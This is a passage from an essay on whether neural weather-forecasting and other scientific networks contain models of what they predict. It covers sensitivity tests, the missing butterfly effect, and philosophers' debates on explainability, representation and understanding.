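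In the third and hardest experiment, the researchers lowered the height of one pressure level by 100 m in one region, without changing the wind or temperature to match. In the real atmosphere, air would begin to flow towards the low, and the Earth's rotation would turn it until it flowed around the low instead. In the network's forecast, the air was moving inwards at about 5 m/s after one hour. After three hours, it was moving at 10 m/s and had turned clockwise. After six, it was blowing nearly parallel to the height contours, and the low's depth had shrunk from 100 m to 58 m. When the researchers repeated the experiment at the equator, where the turning effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

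Finally, they placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hPa deep didn't intensify, while deeper ones quickly became hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that would otherwise have intensified soon died away. This is physically right because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour.

These results are good evidence against the idea that the network only matches patterns without regard to cause and effect. However, Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and didn't repeat them with a physics-based model, so they claim only qualitative agreement.

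The hurricanes also had many precedents in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a version of FourCastNet on data that excluded every period with a hurricane of category 3 or above, then tested it on 20 category 5 storms, where it failed completely. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a weakening storm whose central pressure never fell below 980 hPa, while the pressure in ERA5 reached 960 hPa. The training data included equally low pressures outside the tropics, but wind and pressure are related differently there.

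When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there, though less well. It had therefore learned something general about hurricanes, but not a law that would let it forecast strong storms after seeing only weak ones. A network's sensitivities may be right over the range of weather it has seen and wrong beyond it. They don't fail in every unfamiliar situation, however. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) found that their network responded in a physically consistent way to some idealised starting conditions outside its training data.

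### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

Accurate forecasts don't mathematically guarantee accurate sensitivities. Suppose a network predicts braking distance correctly except for a ripple of 0.1 m that repeats every 0.1 m/s. Near 20 m/s, its prediction is never more than 0.1 m off, but the ripple changes the slope by up to 6.3 m per m/s in either direction. The true slope there is only 2.9 m per m/s, so at some speeds the predicted distance gets shorter as the car gets faster.

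Networks are usually trained to get the values right, which controls the slopes only indirectly. Chen, Zhan and colleagues tested how much this matters using simulations of a fluid layer heated from below and cooled from above, in which warm plumes rise and cool ones sink. They trained four kinds of network on 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. They compared the networks' slopes with those from an adjoint of the same simulation, so differences in the equations or grids couldn't explain a mismatch.

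The quantity of interest was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps later. They measured agreement in two ways, where g is the adjoint's list of sensitivities and ĝ is the network's:

relative error = |ĝ − g| / |g|

cosine similarity = ĝ·g / (|ĝ||g|)

For the three towns, the true sensitivities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. A network whose sensitivities were all half as large would have a cosine similarity of 1, because they are in the right proportions, but a relative error of 0.5. A network whose sensitivities were all zero would have a relative error of 1.

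| Network | Rank for forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of sensitivities | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | almost 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | almost 2 | 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps. Yet for three of them, the sensitivities were further from the truth than a list of zeros would have been. The adjoint's sensitivities formed a continuous band leading back along the path of a plume, but the Swin Transformer's broke up into patches of opposite sign, although it was the second most accurate forecaster.

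The results from these four networks show that accuracy and fidelity can't be inferred from each other, but they can't show that the two are unrelated, because the most accurate network also had the best sensitivities. The differences in sensitivities had practical effects. When the researchers gave each network a range of slightly different starting states, the networks with worse sensitivities were also worse at predicting how the uncertainty would spread.

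This was a two-dimensional fluid in a box, and networks could do better or worse on the real atmosphere. In *ExtremePhysBench*, a set of tests on extreme weather, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two forecasts for the tropical cyclone Meari. The forecasts' errors differed by at most 10 per cent for each of 15 quantities, but their scores differed by 9.51 points on a 100-point measure of how well they reproduced the relationships between wind, temperature and moisture. That measure concerns a forecast's structure and not its sensitivities, but like a test of sensitivities, it detects something that ordinary errors miss.

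Often there is no matching adjoint to compare with. Chen, Zhan and colleagues also studied a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from the previous 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data. They averaged its sensitivities over 11 El Niño events and checked that the patterns held when any one of the strongest events was left out. The sensitivities also correctly predicted how the network would respond to larger input changes. Finally, the patterns fitted known physics, such as westerly winds pushing warm water eastwards and a cool tropical Atlantic favouring El Niño.

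Only the last of these checks compares the network with the ocean. The second shows that the slopes describe the network well, which would be true even if the network had the wrong physics. The researchers therefore describe their result as consistent with established physics, not as direct validation.

### The missing butterfly effect

A forecasting system should also respond correctly to extremely small changes in its inputs. In simulations, tiny disturbances grow very fast in thunderstorms, spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks make even the largest weather patterns unpredictable. Smaller disturbances grow faster at first, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. The butterfly effect in the strict sense requires this faster growth, not just the steady doubling of errors found in ordinary chaos.

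Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six networks, counting NeuralGCM, which combines a network with a conventional fluid solver. They ran each one from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. They measured how far the forecasts spread apart by

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

where u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is taken across the five forecasts. In a detailed physics-based simulation, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining.

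None of the networks reproduced this. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start. FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM showed some fast growth, but it was noise spread evenly over the globe, unconnected to rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth came from rounding errors in the hardware, and it vanished when the researchers ran the same network on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

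After about two days, the differences grew at much the same rate in the networks as in the simulations. The networks therefore reproduce the growth of errors as large as those forecasters face, but not of much smaller ones. Smoothness doesn't seem to fully explain this failure, because a simulation about as smooth as most of the networks still had fast initial growth. Selz and Craig suspect that the training data are the cause.

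Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) make this suspicion more precise in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They hypothesize that coarse-graining, the omission of small, fast processes such as individual gusts and clouds from the training data, removes the butterfly effect and also improves the forecasts. A network can learn the average effect of the small scales on the large ones without reproducing the rapid error growth at small scales.

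They first trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. A network trained on ERA5 could predict 6.5 days into the past with useful skill, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting the past ought to be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information. Milk stirred into coffee, for example, soon looks the same however it was poured in. Simulations of such systems blow up when run backwards.

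To isolate the cause, they used Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well, could also run backwards, and had no butterfly effect. When networks with the same design were given the full data, their errors grew rapidly, as they do in the true equations. These networks failed when run backwards, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

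Pangu-Weather has four versions, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step got shorter, small differences between forecasts began to grow in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This fits the hypothesis but can't establish it alone, since the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version, which gives its errors more chances to build up. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also don't claim that the growth is the real butterfly effect. The fastest growth wasn't always where it was raining, and at the smallest scales the forecasts eventually spread too far apart.

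The Lorenz 96 experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the data while keeping the design and the training goal the same. They count against the idea that networks miss the effect mainly because their training goal favors predicting an average. Networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on a simulated climate also missed the effect, so the mix of observations and simulation in data such as ERA5 can't be the only cause.

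### Networks that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer networks produce many possible forecasts instead of one, which might help them handle uncertainty better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such networks with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each system produced 50 forecasts for the five days from 26 June 2021.

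In all four models, the differences between forecasts moved from small scales to large ones over time, as they should. At scales of about 400 km, the probabilistic version of NeuralGCM began with differences less than a tenth as large as those in ECMWF's system. These should have grown quickly but didn't. The other three, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and AIFS-ENS, began with differences about as large as those in ECMWF's system, where growth at this scale had already levelled off. Physics therefore predicts no further growth in these three, so its absence doesn't show whether they would amplify a much smaller disturbance correctly.

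The researchers also looked at how energy moves between scales. On balance, energy in the atmosphere moves from smaller eddies to larger ones, and ECMWF's forecasts lost energy at small scales over the five days. NeuralGCM's forecasts did too, but they lost less than they should have and had too little small-scale energy to begin with. The other three models had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but didn't move it between scales correctly. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy at small scales, perhaps because they generate their range of forecasts from noise that is independent from place to place.

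A snapshot can therefore look realistic even when the changes are unrealistic, just as a forecast can be accurate even when its sensitivities are wrong. However, this experiment covered only one starting date and used ECMWF's simulation as the standard.

### Faithful to physics or explainable to people

Sensitivity fidelity is a relation between a system and its target, whereas explainability is one between the system and people. Weather networks clearly illustrate that a system can have either without the other.

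IFactFormer-RB reproduced most of the pattern of the fluid's sensitivities, but nobody has explained how its layers do this. Chen, Zhan and colleagues offer only hypotheses about why its design worked better than the others. Weather networks in general also lack such an explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have so far seldom studied these networks with the methods used to reverse-engineer language models.

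The rule "tomorrow will be like today" is easy to explain, but it can get the influences wrong. For the three towns, it makes C's future temperature depend only on C's present temperature, when nearly all the influence comes from A and B. Its cosine similarity with the true sensitivities is 0.06. The fast error growth in FourCastNet is a real example of an explainable error. Selz and Craig could explain roughly where it came from, and the cause was unrelated to the weather.

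If a network's sensitivities for Xynthia match the adjoint's, a meteorologist can explain them by pointing to the moist air that fed the storm. A defender of the explainability criterion might therefore argue that fidelity makes a network explainable. But like the story of the two braking cars, this explains why the sensitivities are right, not how the network computes them. If the criterion accepts this kind of explanation, it tests fidelity and no longer requires people to understand the network.

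Sensitivity fidelity also has problems as a definition of having a model. It comes in degrees, and it depends on the quantity, the range of weather and the size of the change being tested. The 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, for example, responds sensibly when a hurricane has no moisture but wrongly to tiny changes in the starting conditions. Requiring a perfect match would rule out every simulation that scientists now use, and would mean that no model could be mistaken. Two systems with identical sensitivities can also work differently inside.

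The comparison also needs a standard that people trust. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a network isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a simulation, since simulations have known faults and the network may forecast better. Fidelity is therefore better treated as evidence that a network tracks something about how the atmosphere works, which is probably true if it responds correctly to many changes it never saw in training. Such responses are stronger evidence than forecast accuracy, and people can test for them without being able to explain the network.

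### What physics a network might contain

If weather networks track how the atmosphere works, they may not use physicists' equations to do it. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the networks solve different physical equations.

They cite evidence that the networks' forecasts tend to be good or bad on the same days, and that the networks' internal activity is similar despite their different designs. Slides by Craig and colleagues give preliminary figures for how closely two networks match in which places they treat as having similar weather, where 1 is a complete match. Different versions of GraphCast score about 0.95. GraphCast and Aurora score about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 in the middle latitudes in winter. This suggests that the two networks share a description of the atmosphere, but the similarity could also come simply from their overlapping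 training data.

The rest is proposal and hypothesis. Each layer of such a network adds a small change to the activity at each point on its grid:

Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ + vᵢ(Xᵢ)

With enough layers, this looks like an equation of motion, in which X is a position and v is a velocity. Craig and colleagues propose treating the activity at each grid point as the position of a particle in a many-dimensional space, where distant particles can influence one another. They hypothesise that the particles move downhill towards the minimum of a quantity that the network has learned, which they call a free energy. In the slides, they call the step to downhill motion "not rigorous" and list as open questions what the dimensions mean and how the free energy depends on them.

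The hypothesis does predict the order in which the layers work. Downhill motion should slow as it nears the bottom, so if the largest steps correspond to the largest weather patterns, the early layers should settle those patterns and later layers should fill in detail. Craig and colleagues found this order in GraphCast and Aurora. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) translated the activity after each layer into an ordinary weather map and found the same order, including in a third network, ArchesWeather.

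However, many procedures work from coarse to fine, including how most people draw a face, so the order is weak evidence for a free energy in particular. The translated maps also showed that much of the forecasting happens in the first and last parts of the network, which convert the weather into internal activity and back. Even a correct account of the layers in between would not explain that part of the forecast.

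## Whether neural networks used in science are models of their subject

Meteorologists forecast with neural networks whose inner workings nobody has fully described, and doctors, chemists and economists use networks similarly. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a weather network is a scientific model of the atmosphere, as a set of equations is, or an instrument more like a thermometer. The dispute is mostly about the whole fitted function, not the activity inside the network. The explainability criterion should be most plausible here, because scientists build models to reason with.

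### Learning from a model without seeing inside it

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves the board was segregated, even though no coin moved merely because it was in a local minority.

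The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), uses Schelling's model to argue that people can learn from a model without knowing its inner details. It makes no difference whether Schelling's rule runs on a checkerboard or a computer, or which coin moves. A lack of evidence about real neighbourhoods limited what people could learn from the model. It gave a how-possibly explanation, meaning it showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, not that they had. Researchers didn't test this until the early 1990s, when they found limited evidence that such preferences actually cause segregation. Sullivan calls a shortage of this kind of evidence "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits understanding far more than opacity does.

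To separate the two, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicts 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It did worse than its makers expected on diabetes without complications. They suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about who has the disease. If so, the network's predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions instead of the causes of illness.

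The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it distinguished them correctly 91 per cent of the time, and for women the figure was 83 per cent. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

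This last case is a good argument that explaining a network isn't enough to understand its target. If we knew exactly how the network used every pixel, we would know which cues it relied on, but we would still need separate evidence about hormones.

Opacity may matter more than Sullivan suggests. People know the rule for Schelling's board, so they can ignore how a computer carries it out. With a network, they can look up every multiplication but don't know what rule the multiplications add up to, a gap kripken described using Marr's levels. Sullivan agrees that people learn very little from a system if they know only its inputs and outputs, but thinks networks are less opaque than that, because their makers know how they trained them and can use saliency maps to see roughly what the networks respond to. However, some saliency maps, such as those from guided backpropagation, look much the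 same even after someone scrambles the network's weights.

The how-possibly explanations also differ. Schelling's board shows one way segregation could come about. Deep Patient shows that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia. This explains how the prediction is possible, but not how the illness could arise. Beisbart similarly objects that researchers who haven't investigated the network don't understand why a particular patient is ill. They would at least need to know which parts of the patient's record led to the prediction.

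### Whether the parts of a network represent anything

Sullivan's later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2024), argues that networks used in science function as highly idealised toy models. Toy models like Schelling's board distort nearly everything about their targets, yet philosophers still accept that they represent those targets. Sullivan argues that poor resemblance therefore shouldn't disqualify networks from representing their targets either.

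Duede also classes networks as highly idealised models, but for a different reason. A network's inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, such as a patient's weight or tomorrow's temperature, so the network does represent a target. We don't know how much of its interior also stands for something. In a simple regression equation, nearly every term does. But a lattice gas simulates a fluid on a flat grid in discrete time steps, and hardly any part of it resembles a real fluid. Studying the grid to learn what water is made of would be badly misleading, yet the simulation as a whole reproduces large-scale patterns of flow. Duede thinks we have no good reason to believe that networks represent their targets in any more detail than a lattice gas represents a fluid.

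One group of chemists trained a network to predict the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements, and concluded that it had learned essential chemistry. They reported that its first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers had more to do with how elements interact. Duede replies that the researchers assumed from the start that the layers hold chemical concepts and interpreted the patterns accordingly. Each layer transforms the output of the previous one, but that doesn't make it a representation of something in the world. Duede compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which is a picture of the painting rather than of the orchard.

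One might answer that the network's concepts are real but too complicated for people to recognise. Duede asks what reason we could have to believe they exist if nobody could interpret them even in principle.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who posits hidden concepts without testing for them. But people can sometimes have evidence that a concept is there without understanding it. A computer might find a quantity in a weather network that always matched some function of 500 measurements of the air, and changing that quantity might change the forecast as a real change in the air would. People could check both results, and so have a reason to believe in the quantity, without understanding what the function means.

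Duede's other main argument is based on how networks spread information across their units. If every unit helps to represent everything, then retraining the network, or changing one weight, alters what all the units contribute, so it would be surprising if any single unit had a fixed meaning.

Freiesleben and colleagues agree, and cite a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. They call a model elementwise representational if each of its variables, relations and parameters stands for something in the target. Newton's account of two bodies attracting each other fits this definition, but neural networks generally don't. They conclude that looking for a network's meaning in its single elements is hopeless.

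That may be right about single units in many networks, although the sentiment neuron is an exception, and Cammarata's preliminary figures for a recent language model suggest there are many others. More importantly, meaning can be spread across many units. The waves in the modular-addition network were, and Nanda and colleagues still found them and showed that the network depended on them. Duede claims only that we have no good reason *in general* to think that networks represent their targets in detail, which is compatible with a few well-studied exceptions. But the exceptions show that we have to examine each network to find out whether it does, because we can't tell from its architecture.

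A more general reason to think that networks represent their targets is that they predict well. Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel 2024) argues that a version of this reasoning extends to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

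This is more convincing when the successes are more varied. The taxi network trained on shortest routes gave almost perfect directions despite having a very poor map, and three of the four fluid networks forecast well even though their sensitivities were badly wrong. Beisbart allows that a network that succeeded over an extremely broad range of cases would probably have to track the relevant laws or causes. But most networks in science do one narrow job, which may require only correlations.

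### Drawing conclusions from the whole network

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that even if a network's weights stand for nothing, scientists can use it to reason about the world by drawing inferences from the network as a whole. They call this holistic representationality. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) sets out the sceptical argument they are answering, that a structure without meaning can't support inferences about a target and so can't be a scientific representation of it.

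Their imaginary researcher wants to know how students' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese. With the straight-line formula this is easy, because one number in it, 0.77, describes the relationship, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The network is more accurate but contains no such number, so the researcher has to extract the answer in five steps:

1. Put the question in mathematical form. Here it is the expected mathematics grade Y of students with a given Portuguese grade P, written E[Y | P].
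2. Check that a perfect network could answer it. A perfect network trained to minimise squared error would give E[Y | X], the expected mathematics grade for each full set of student attributes X. Averaging this over all the students with the same Portuguese grade gives E[Y | P], so the question has an answer.
3. Choose a calculation that gets the answer out of a network. In this case it is the same average, applied to the network's predictions. The calculation must be continuous, so that a nearly perfect network gives a nearly correct answer.
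4. Estimate the answer from the available data. The researcher adds copies of each student's record with the Portuguese grade moved by one, two or three points either way, because a student's performance varies from day to day and teachers don't all mark alike.
5. Work out how uncertain the answer is.

The uncertainty has two sources. The network isn't perfect, which causes what Freiesleben and colleagues call model error, and the average covers a limited number of students, which causes estimation error. To measure both, the researcher retrains the network on different samples of the data, repeats the average on different samples, and sees how much the answer varies. The 95 per cent interval is then

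answer ± t√V

where V is the variance of the answer across these repetitions and t is about 2. For Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, the interval is narrow and the expected mathematics grade rises clearly. Below 8 and above 17 there are few students, and the interval is so wide that the true relationship could be quite different. Most of this uncertainty is model error.

The interval depends on the assumption that the training method gets the right answer on average, which nobody can test. If every retrained network made the same mistake, their answers would agree closely and the interval would be narrow but wrong.

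In this example, the researcher could have averaged the students' recorded mathematics grades instead of using the network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their procedure for cases where the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or still in the future, so that the network can predict the missing outcomes.

They also distinguish this use of a network from auditing it. An auditor may want to know what the network does with combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a fast car on a wet road in the traffic records from the partial-dependence example. A scientist who wants to learn about traffic should leave these combinations out.

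But if they are left out, the procedure may not find the effect of speed. In those records, where the cars do 10 m/s in the wet and 30 m/s in the dry, it would find expected stopping distances of 14.6 m and 65.5 m, a difference of 51 m. Speeding up from 10 to 30 m/s would add 58 m on the dry road and 117 m on the wet road. The 51 m correctly describes the traffic, but it isn't the effect of speed. Freiesleben and colleagues say that their procedure generally finds only associations. It could show that students who are good at Portuguese tend to be good at mathematics, but not that tutoring in Portuguese would raise their mathematics grades.

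The procedure doesn't involve examining the network's internals, so it can't be used to determine whether the network has an internal model. But it does show that scientists can learn about the world from a fitted function they can't explain.

### Explaining a thunderstorm with a network

Scientists often want to know why something happened, which takes more than an association. Suppose a forecaster runs a weather network and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart asks what else has to be true before the forecaster understands, from the network, why the storm occurred. Drawing on several theories of understanding, including those of de Regt and Hills, Beisbart arrives at five conditions:

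- The network contains an explanation of the storm.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its main points.
- The forecaster accepts it.
- The forecaster has good reasons to accept it.
- The forecaster can work with it, for instance by inferring what would have happened in drier air.

The first condition causes most of the difficulty. Beisbart writes out the network's prediction as an argument: the air had a certain temperature and pressure this morning; this evening's weather depends on those values in the way the network's function describes; so there will be a storm this evening. The middle step doesn't state a law of nature or name a cause or mechanism. It might break down into steps that do, in which case the network contains an explanation, but a forecaster who has only trained and run the network can't tell whether it does.

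Another difficulty is that a weather network's calculation includes details that are irrelevant to a storm, which a good explanation of the storm would leave out. The network outputs long lists of numbers, and the storm is a pattern in some of them.

Beisbart considers how a forecaster might meet the other conditions in a weaker sense. The forecaster could accept that the network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is, much as one can trust that Berta knows where the party is. A long record of good forecasts might justify this trust. But the forecaster couldn't use an unknown explanation to work anything out, just as trusting Berta doesn't tell one how to get to the party.

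After thousands of runs, the forecaster might be able to guess how the network will respond to drier air. Beisbart counts this as some understanding of how things in the atmosphere are connected, but not of why the storm happened, because the guesses don't come from an explanation. The forecaster could also run the network with drier air as input and see what it predicts. Beisbart argues that any understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, whereas the question was whether the person understands.

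The network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the planets seems to meet the first condition, since some of its variables match Newton's gravitational forces. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had built the network as a set of bodies joined by forces and had assumed Newton's second and third laws, so it only had to find the values of the forces. Beisbart's description seems right about this network, but it isn't true of every case, since the modular-addition network uses rotating angles that nobody built into it.

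Beisbart's conditions apply to a single prediction, and scientists can learn more by comparing several. In one study that Beisbart discusses, climate researchers trained a system on monthly changes in the Earth's temperature and on the factors that add energy to the atmosphere or remove it. They ran it once with the human contribution to those factors and once without. It reproduced the observed warming only with the human contribution, which suggests that people caused at least part of the warming. The researchers could draw this conclusion without knowing how the system worked inside, but they had to know that it had the relationship right and that the effect of changing an input wasn't due to some cause they had left out. Even then, the comparison didn't show how the human contribution warms the planet.

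All five conditions are about what it takes for a person to understand something. One is that the network contains an explanation and another is that the forecaster can use it, so a network might contain a good explanation of the storm that no forecaster ever finds. If explainability belongs in this account, it is among the conditions that concern the forecaster.

### Whether the network is an instrument

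*Are the AI models used in science really models?* (2026) argues that in most sciences the neural network isn't a model, though everyone discussed so far has been willing to call it a model of some kind. The paper finds that economists use networks mainly to predict things, such as the returns on shares, and to measure things they can't observe directly. Neither purpose is to explain how something could happen, which is what Sullivan takes toy models to be for.

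The main example is a study of crop burning in India. Farmers often burn the stubble in their fields after the harvest, which causes severe air pollution. A team of economists offered some of them money not to. One group would get the whole sum after the harvest if they hadn't burned their fields, another would get part of it in advance, and a third was offered nothing.

Traces of burning disappear within days, so inspectors would have had to visit each field at the right moment to check who had burned. The economists instead trained a system to recognise burn scars in satellite images. They found that promising to pay the whole sum afterwards made no difference, while paying part of it in advance significantly reduced burning. The system was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but the economists had considered a neural network and could have used one.

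The paper relies on the philosopher Eran Tal's distinction between instrument indications and measurement outcomes. An instrument indication is a property of the instrument at the end of a measurement, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer. A measurement outcome is the value that people then assign to what they are studying, such as the boiling point of a liquid. Scientists use models to get from indications to outcomes. If five thermometers give slightly different readings, scientists can use a model of the thermometers' errors to combine the readings into one boiling point.

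In the fields example, the trained system supplies only the indications, which are the predicted burn scars. The outcome is whether the farmer burned the stubble. The model is the further reasoning by which a scar counts as evidence that the farmer burned the field.

The paper is persuasive about what economists want from these systems, but its distinction between instrument and model is hard to maintain. The system's reading is just a number, whereas a burn scar is a property of the field. Going from the colours in a satellite image to a scar on the ground already means inferring a fact about the world from a reading.

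The argument would also apply to physics-based weather simulations. The paper treats predictions of share returns as indications partly because economists combine them with other information before settling on a forecast. Meteorologists do the same with the output of these simulations, and nobody concludes that the simulations aren't models of the atmosphere.

An instrument can also contain a model. The paper accepts that some models serve as instruments, since physicists can use a model of a pendulum to measure gravity. A satellite-navigation receiver measures its own position, and its software has to calculate the satellites' positions in orbit to do so. A network that analyzes satellite images could likewise have an internal model of how burnt stubble fades.

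This view's reason for denying that networks are models does not depend on whether people can explain them. The paper's standard example of an instrument that isn't a model is the thermometer, and anyone can explain why the mercury rises when the liquid gets hotter. If somebody fully explained the burn-scar system, economists would go on using it to measure burning, and by the paper's argument it would still be an instrument.

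Only one of these positions denies that networks are models, and its reason isn't that people can't explain them. Sullivan and Duede count opaque networks as models, and Freiesleben and colleagues use them as models without examining their internal workings. These philosophers disagree about how much people must know about a network before they can use it to understand its subject. Sullivan thinks a rough idea of the network is enough if there is good outside evidence, while Beisbart thinks scientists have to find the explanation inside it. Beisbart has the better case when scientists want to explain a particular storm or illness, but Sullivan is right that finding an explanation inside the network wouldn't show that it is true of the world.

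### Explanations that only approximate the network

Scientists rarely have a full explanation of a network. They use attribution methods and similar tools after training to produce post-hoc explanations. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object that these explanations only approximate what the network does, and recommend systems simple enough to follow from the start.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that the critics make the wrong comparison. Let f be the real phenomenon, h the network that imitates it, and p the simplified explanation of the network. Critics ask how well p matches h, but scientists care about how p relates to f, which they can test directly. Oh accepts that p will be partly false, and argues that this is tolerable if scientists are open about its limits and check what it suggests against new evidence. Physicists and biologists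 also learn a great deal from models they know to be simplified.

Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks to tell whether slices of human pancreas came from people with the disease, then used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue.

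The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance from fat cells to the islets, the clusters of cells that produce the hormones. After allowing for differences in age, sex and body mass, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, which might mean that substances from the fat affect how the islets work.

The network helped the researchers discover something, but their evidence about the fat cells is the distances they measured in the tissue. The finding would stand even if the attribution method had misdescribed the network and drawn their attention to the fat cells by luck. The study therefore supports post-hoc explanations as a source of ideas, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they reveal how the network tells one slice from another.

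Oh also argues that Rudin's simple systems are approximations too, because they simplify the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a network. That is true, but a simple system can only misrepresent the world. With a post-hoc explanation, the network can misrepresent the world and the explanation can misrepresent the network. The second kind of error hardly matters when researchers can measure the tissue themselves, but it matters much more to a doctor who has to decide about a patient today with only the explanation to go on. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests mainly on one study and doesn't specify how inaccurate an explanation can be before it stops being useful.

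### Having a model without understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system can have a world model of something without understanding it. If they're right, that is another reason to distinguish having a model from understanding. By a world model they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change, which is more than Li and colleagues require. They don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

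One of their cases comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. The computer tests whether a number is prime, and if it finds a divisor, a wave of falling dominoes runs down a particular path. When someone enters 641, one domino on that path never falls. A system that tracked every domino could report that this one stayed up because its neighbours did, and could trace this back to the start. But its report would leave out the best explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

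A system can also check that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the earlier ones without understanding why the steps come in that order. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares (for example, 13 = 4 + 9). Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but struggle to understand it.

Gupta and Pruthi's last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody understands this theory unless they know what problem it was meant to solve. Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, and the jumps look arbitrary to someone who doesn't know that.

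One reply is that a richer world model could include these things, with a state for "641 is prime" alongside the states of the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi object that if we can add any state we like, no failure of understanding could count against the theory that understanding consists in having a world model.

This objection works against adding states on paper, but less well against looking for them in a real network. Researchers could use probes and interventions to test whether a network represents primality, as they did for the Othello board. These tests could easily find no such representation, so the claim that a network has one isn't empty.

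The examples also differ in how much they show. Primality is a fact about the dominoes' behaviour, so we can fairly say that a system that misses it has an incomplete model of the domino computer. The problem Bohr was trying to solve is a fact about the history of physics, not about atoms. A network that correctly predicted every line in hydrogen's spectrum, using internal states that matched the atom's energy levels, would have a model of the atom even if it had no information about Bohr. A student who wanted to understand Bohr's theory would still have to learn about the problem elsewhere.

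## Explainability as a condition for using a model

If explainability is a condition for using a model, a bank shouldn't use a network to decide who gets a loan until someone can explain why slightly more debt changes an approval to a rejection, even if the network has a good model of borrowers. Some researchers want such decisions left to systems that people can interpret, while others think people can trust a reliable system without being able to explain it.

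### Rudin's case for systems that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use systems that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules, instead of using a black box and explaining it afterwards. A black box here is a system that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

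Rudin's central claim is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler system that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent.

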